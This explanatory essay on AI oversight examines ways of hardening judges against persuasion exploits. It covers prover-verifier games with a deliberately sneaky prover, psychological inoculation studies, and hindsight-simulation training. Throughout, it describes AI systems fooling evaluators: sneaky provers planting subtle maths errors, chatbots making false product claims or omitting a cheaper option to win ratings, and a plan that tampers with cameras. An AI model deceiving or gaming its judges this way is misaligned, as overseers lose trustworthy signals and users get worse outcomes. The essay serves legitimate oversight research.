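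The guarantee also holds only if the person judges the last, smallest claims correctly. If people share a mistaken belief about those claims, a prover can earn points by steering the debate towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they leave unsolved.

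## Experiments in training and equipping the judge

An opponent can't protect a judge who fails to recognize a good objection, so researchers have also tried hardening, which means changing the judge, or the help the judge gets, to make persuasion exploits less likely to succeed. A developer could train judges on misleading texts, train models to write texts that are easier to check, or ask judges for a score only after they have seen the consequences.

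### Searching for manipulation on purpose

In an online post in 2023, Davidson proposed having AI systems search for ways of manipulating people in controlled settings, then training people to detect whatever the search finds. This is adversarial training with a person in place of the model. A program of this kind would need roughly these steps:

1. Developers choose questions whose answers they know but the judges don't.
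2. An AI system argues for wrong answers and earns a reward when the judges believe it.
3. Developers show the judges which texts fooled them and how.
4. The judges practice on a mixture of honest and misleading texts, and the search begins again against the better-trained judges.

The honest texts are essential, because judges who practice only on misleading ones can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

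Commenters objected that the proposal needs questions with known answers. Without an answer key, developers can't tell whether an AI has manipulated a judge or correctly changed the judge's mind. One partial solution is to use questions that specialists have settled and test people who don't know the subject. But the judges would then have to apply what they learned to questions that nobody has settled, where the signs of manipulation might be different.

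The other objection was that the discoveries are dangerous. Texts that reliably manipulate people would be useful to anyone who wanted to do that, and a model trained to write them would be even more useful. Controlled settings limit accidental harm but don't prevent theft, and training judges means showing the techniques to thousands of people. Developers could restrict the search to mild techniques, but that would leave judges unprepared for stronger ones.

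### A small verifier against a sneaky prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar cycle with an AI judge. They wanted to make a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems legible, meaning clear and easy to check. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote the solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored them without seeing the correct answers. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

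Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions, learning to score the correct ones higher. In the first round, the incorrect solutions were the prover's ordinary mistakes.
2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
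3. The prover's new solutions joined the verifier's training data. Both models went back to their original weights, and the next round began.

The models started afresh each round, so only the collection of examples changed. Each verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover needed new ones.

The prover's tricks became subtler. In an early sneaky solution, it made several obvious mistakes, such as converting three hours to 150 minutes. A later problem was about two roommates painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the roommates bought four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution followed from that error.

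The verifier also became harder to fool. To check that it hadn't merely learned to resist the provers used in its training, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against it, using three different reward rules. After the first round, none of the new provers found an exploit within 8,000 training steps when the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until the fourth round.

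Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifier under selection by giving it sets of solutions, half of them correct, and checking whether the one it scored highest was correct. Verifiers from later rounds did better. This is strong evidence that adversarial training can make an AI judge better at telling good texts from bad among those a search would select, at least for simple maths. But they acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete, and an attacker with more training or access to the verifier's weights might still succeed.

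When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with phrases about introducing "useful notations". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

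### What happened to the human judges

People took no part in this training. Afterwards, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly 16,000 judgments and never learned whether they were right, so they couldn't improve through feedback.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a prover trained only to get correct answers served as a comparison. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these heavily optimized solutions as judging less optimized ones.

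Prover-verifier training avoided this loss. The contractors judged each round's helpful solutions faster and more accurately than the previous round's, and by the end they judged them about as well as solutions from the prover before training. However, the prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained on correctness alone. OpenAI puts this at half of the possible improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

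Solutions written for a small AI verifier were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because AI judges and people often make different mistakes. But the training changed what people read without making them better judges, so it helps only if the developer controls the model that writes the solutions.

By contrast, people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, which supports the worry that searching for exploits also produces a better manipulator. But the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study of ten people, and because they saw the rounds in order over a month, practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

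The pilot team also tried dropping the honest and misleading roles. They rewarded the prover only for a high score and retrained the verifier on the results each time. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people were not significantly better at judging the solutions. In imitative generalization, retraining the judge on whatever an ordinary search finds may therefore help human readers less than rewarding honest and misleading writers separately.

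With separate roles, the helpful and sneaky provers can also develop different styles, which happened quickly under one reward rule. Training went worse, and Kirchner and colleagues think the difference let the verifier recognize the style instead of finding the errors. Similarly, if every misleading text in a training course for people is melodramatic, the trainees may learn only to distrust melodrama instead of learning to find errors.

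### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model found the answer and another explained it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tried this by training a solver only for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. In a sneaky role, it received the correct answer and argued for a different one.

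The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. A single prover trained by a method like Kirchner's reached only 22.3%, but this comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The single prover had to write its solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main cause of its poor accuracy. They also used much smaller models than OpenAI did and didn't test the translations on people.

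Another weakness is that the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and only the verifier can catch the error. Kim and Lee point out that the translator is then doing the same job as the sneaky translator.

A translation also doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer, which was Barnes's objection to explanation-based reward. This matters little in grade-school maths, where a correct derivation is enough, but more for a forecast.

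Both versions of prover-verifier training need an answer key to label the verifier's training examples and to check whether the prover has done what its role requires. If a developer used people's judgments instead, a wrong solution that fooled people would count as correct, and training would strengthen the exploit, as retraining does with the sled-team story. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on questions with known answers will carry over to others, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

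### Warning people and letting them practice

The closest human equivalent is psychological inoculation, in which researchers warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a weakened example and explain what is wrong with it. In the online game *Bad News*, for instance, players create and spread humorous misinformation and learn six common techniques, such as conspiratorial reasoning.

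*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the effects last in five experiments with 11,759 people. The table shows results from two of them as differences from an untreated group, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The booster was a second message or game about a week after the first.

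| | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message about climate science (1,825 people) | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game (674 people) | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The effects of short videos could also last a month. How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered, and less on how motivated they were to resist misinformation. A developer who trained judges this way would probably have to repeat the training often.

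The climate experiment also shows how hard it is to separate skill from knowledge. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%, but among people who read the inoculation message before the petition, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%. Because of that rise, the message probably taught them the right answer as well as how to resist the petition. Nobody could include the right answer in a message about a question whose answer is unknown.

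### More discerning, or only more suspicious?

Maertens and colleagues measured the game's effect by having people rate the reliability of misleading posts. Lower ratings could mean that players had become better at recognizing misinformation (a rise in d′, in the terms used for AI judges), but they could also mean that players trusted everything less (a rise in c).

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reports that playing the game made people more inclined to call any post false, but had little if any effect on their ability to tell true posts from false ones. A reanalysis of five earlier data sets had found the same pattern. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* also found no significant improvement in that ability.

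Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and found similar results. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20, whereas general suspicion would have lowered both.

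In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford notes that all 33 experiments in the larger analysis came from the research group that did the analysis. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, combining them wouldn't remove it. He adds that an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues found that people became more skeptical but no better at telling true from false. Stafford still thinks the larger analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works, which seems fair.

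Inoculation may also help with only some kinds of false claim. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation that focused on accuracy. People became slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at judging false statements that favored delaying climate action, but not at judging true statements that favored delay or any statements that supported action.

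Practice with feedback looks more promising. When researchers added a short exercise with feedback to two such games, players' discernment improved, mainly because they became better at recognizing real news. The feedback corrects the tendency to reject everything, but giving it requires knowing which items are real.

More suspicion lowers the false positive rate but makes judges reject more correct answers, as the instruction to be conservative did in JUPE. If suspicion lowers every score equally, it doesn't change which text a search chooses.

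These experiments also used misleading texts that stayed the same after people had learned to recognize the techniques, whereas a search would adapt. If judges start to penalize emotional language, neutral texts that may be just as misleading will score higher. In the JUPE tests, plain justifications misled AI judges about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. Learning to recognize rhetorical tricks therefore protects people mainly from writers who keep using them.

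### Scoring a text after its consequences

A judge can also wait for more evidence before rating advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately are partly rating their predictions of how it will turn out, which the advice itself can influence. For example, a shop's chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution makes the customer expect to be happier with it, without making the television any better.

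Their solution is to show judges the likely outcome before asking for a rating. They call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. A user consults the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A separate model simulates what happens next, for example whether the purchase meets the user's needs.
3. The judge rates the chatbot with this outcome in view.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these ratings.

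The simulation must not depend on the chatbot's claims, so that the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making false claims about the outcome, even when the simulation is sometimes wrong.

Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers in an online shop, and with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

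With immediate feedback, a small Llama 2 model earned almost perfect satisfaction ratings, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. The method still worked when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, although its simulations were less accurate, with a utility of 0.12.

Two hundred people then used chatbots built on Llama 3. Each person shopped with one chatbot and rated it before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. People who bought something could then return it.

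| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row clearly shows the problem with immediate ratings. People rated the two chatbots almost identically, although one gave them much worse advice. With hindsight, people had a fact that the conversation couldn't alter, though they were no better at judging the conversation itself.

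The experiment tested human reactions only to the finished chatbots. During training, a larger Llama model judged the chatbots instead of people. Its preferences matched the human majority in all ten scenarios the team checked, which is reassuring, but ten is a small sample. The shopping task was also unusually simple, with a single requirement and an outcome that became clear immediately.

### What hindsight leaves out

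The judge in the main version saw only part of the outcome, and the chatbot could exploit this. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another for $770 that also had them. Learning that the recommended dishwasher had adjustable racks wouldn't reveal that the customer could have saved $180. Lang and colleagues analyzed this problem of incomplete information. A version that showed judges the features of every product would expose the omission, but it requires someone to know the alternatives.

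Delay causes a similar problem. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach those of an ideal judge as the judge sees further ahead, provided that later consequences count for less. The largest possible error from the consequences the judge hasn't seen is

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where N is the number of steps the judge sees, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before it. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over 1 point, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. An outcome one step later says little about advice whose worst effects take years to appear.

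Hindsight can come from real events instead of a simulation, as when experts reviewed research ideas after someone had carried them out. But each project took about 100 hours, which is far too slow for a search that compares thousands of texts.

A simulation is faster, but the judge has to trust it. In the shop experiment, the researchers knew every product's true features, which served as an answer key. For a hypothesis about an unfamiliar technology, the simulated consequences would come from a model's own beliefs, and the judge could not check them independently. If the simulation shows only what people would see, a plan to tamper with the cameras, as in Christiano and colleagues' example, would still get a good rating.

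### How the methods compare

To prevent persuasion exploits in imitative generalization, a method has to improve discrimination, keep working when the search adapts to it, and work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

| | Better discrimination? | Holds against a search that adapts? | Works without known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's proposal | Untested | Untested, though it is designed for this | Only if the judges' skill carries over |
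| Prover-verifier training | Yes for the AI verifier; people judged the final solutions about as well as those from before training | The larger verifiers resisted new attackers for 8,000 steps; untested with people | No |
| Inoculation | Probably some, but disputed and short-lived | Untested | Perhaps, if the same techniques appear |
| Hindsight | Yes, by adding evidence | Removes the reward for false claims about visible outcomes, but not for omissions | Only with real outcomes or a trusted simulation |

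Prover-verifier training has the best evidence on adaptation because Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifier again after training it. In a comparable test with people, researchers would train one group of judges, optimize new texts against them, and measure how many wrong answers they accept compared with an untrained group. The optimizer would need to start from scratch for each group, since texts optimized against untrained judges would make the training look more effective than it is.

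Known answers are the harder requirement, but imitative generalization can supply some. A developer could hide part of D, the set of questions with known answers, and have an AI write hypotheses that fit the rest. Hypotheses that fail on the hidden part would be known to be wrong, and judges could study them alongside sound ones. In the husky example, the developer would hide the photos of huskies on grass, and judges who believed the story about sled teams would learn that it was wrong. If D contains no such photos, the judges would have to recognize that the story is false from what they had learned about other false hypotheses.
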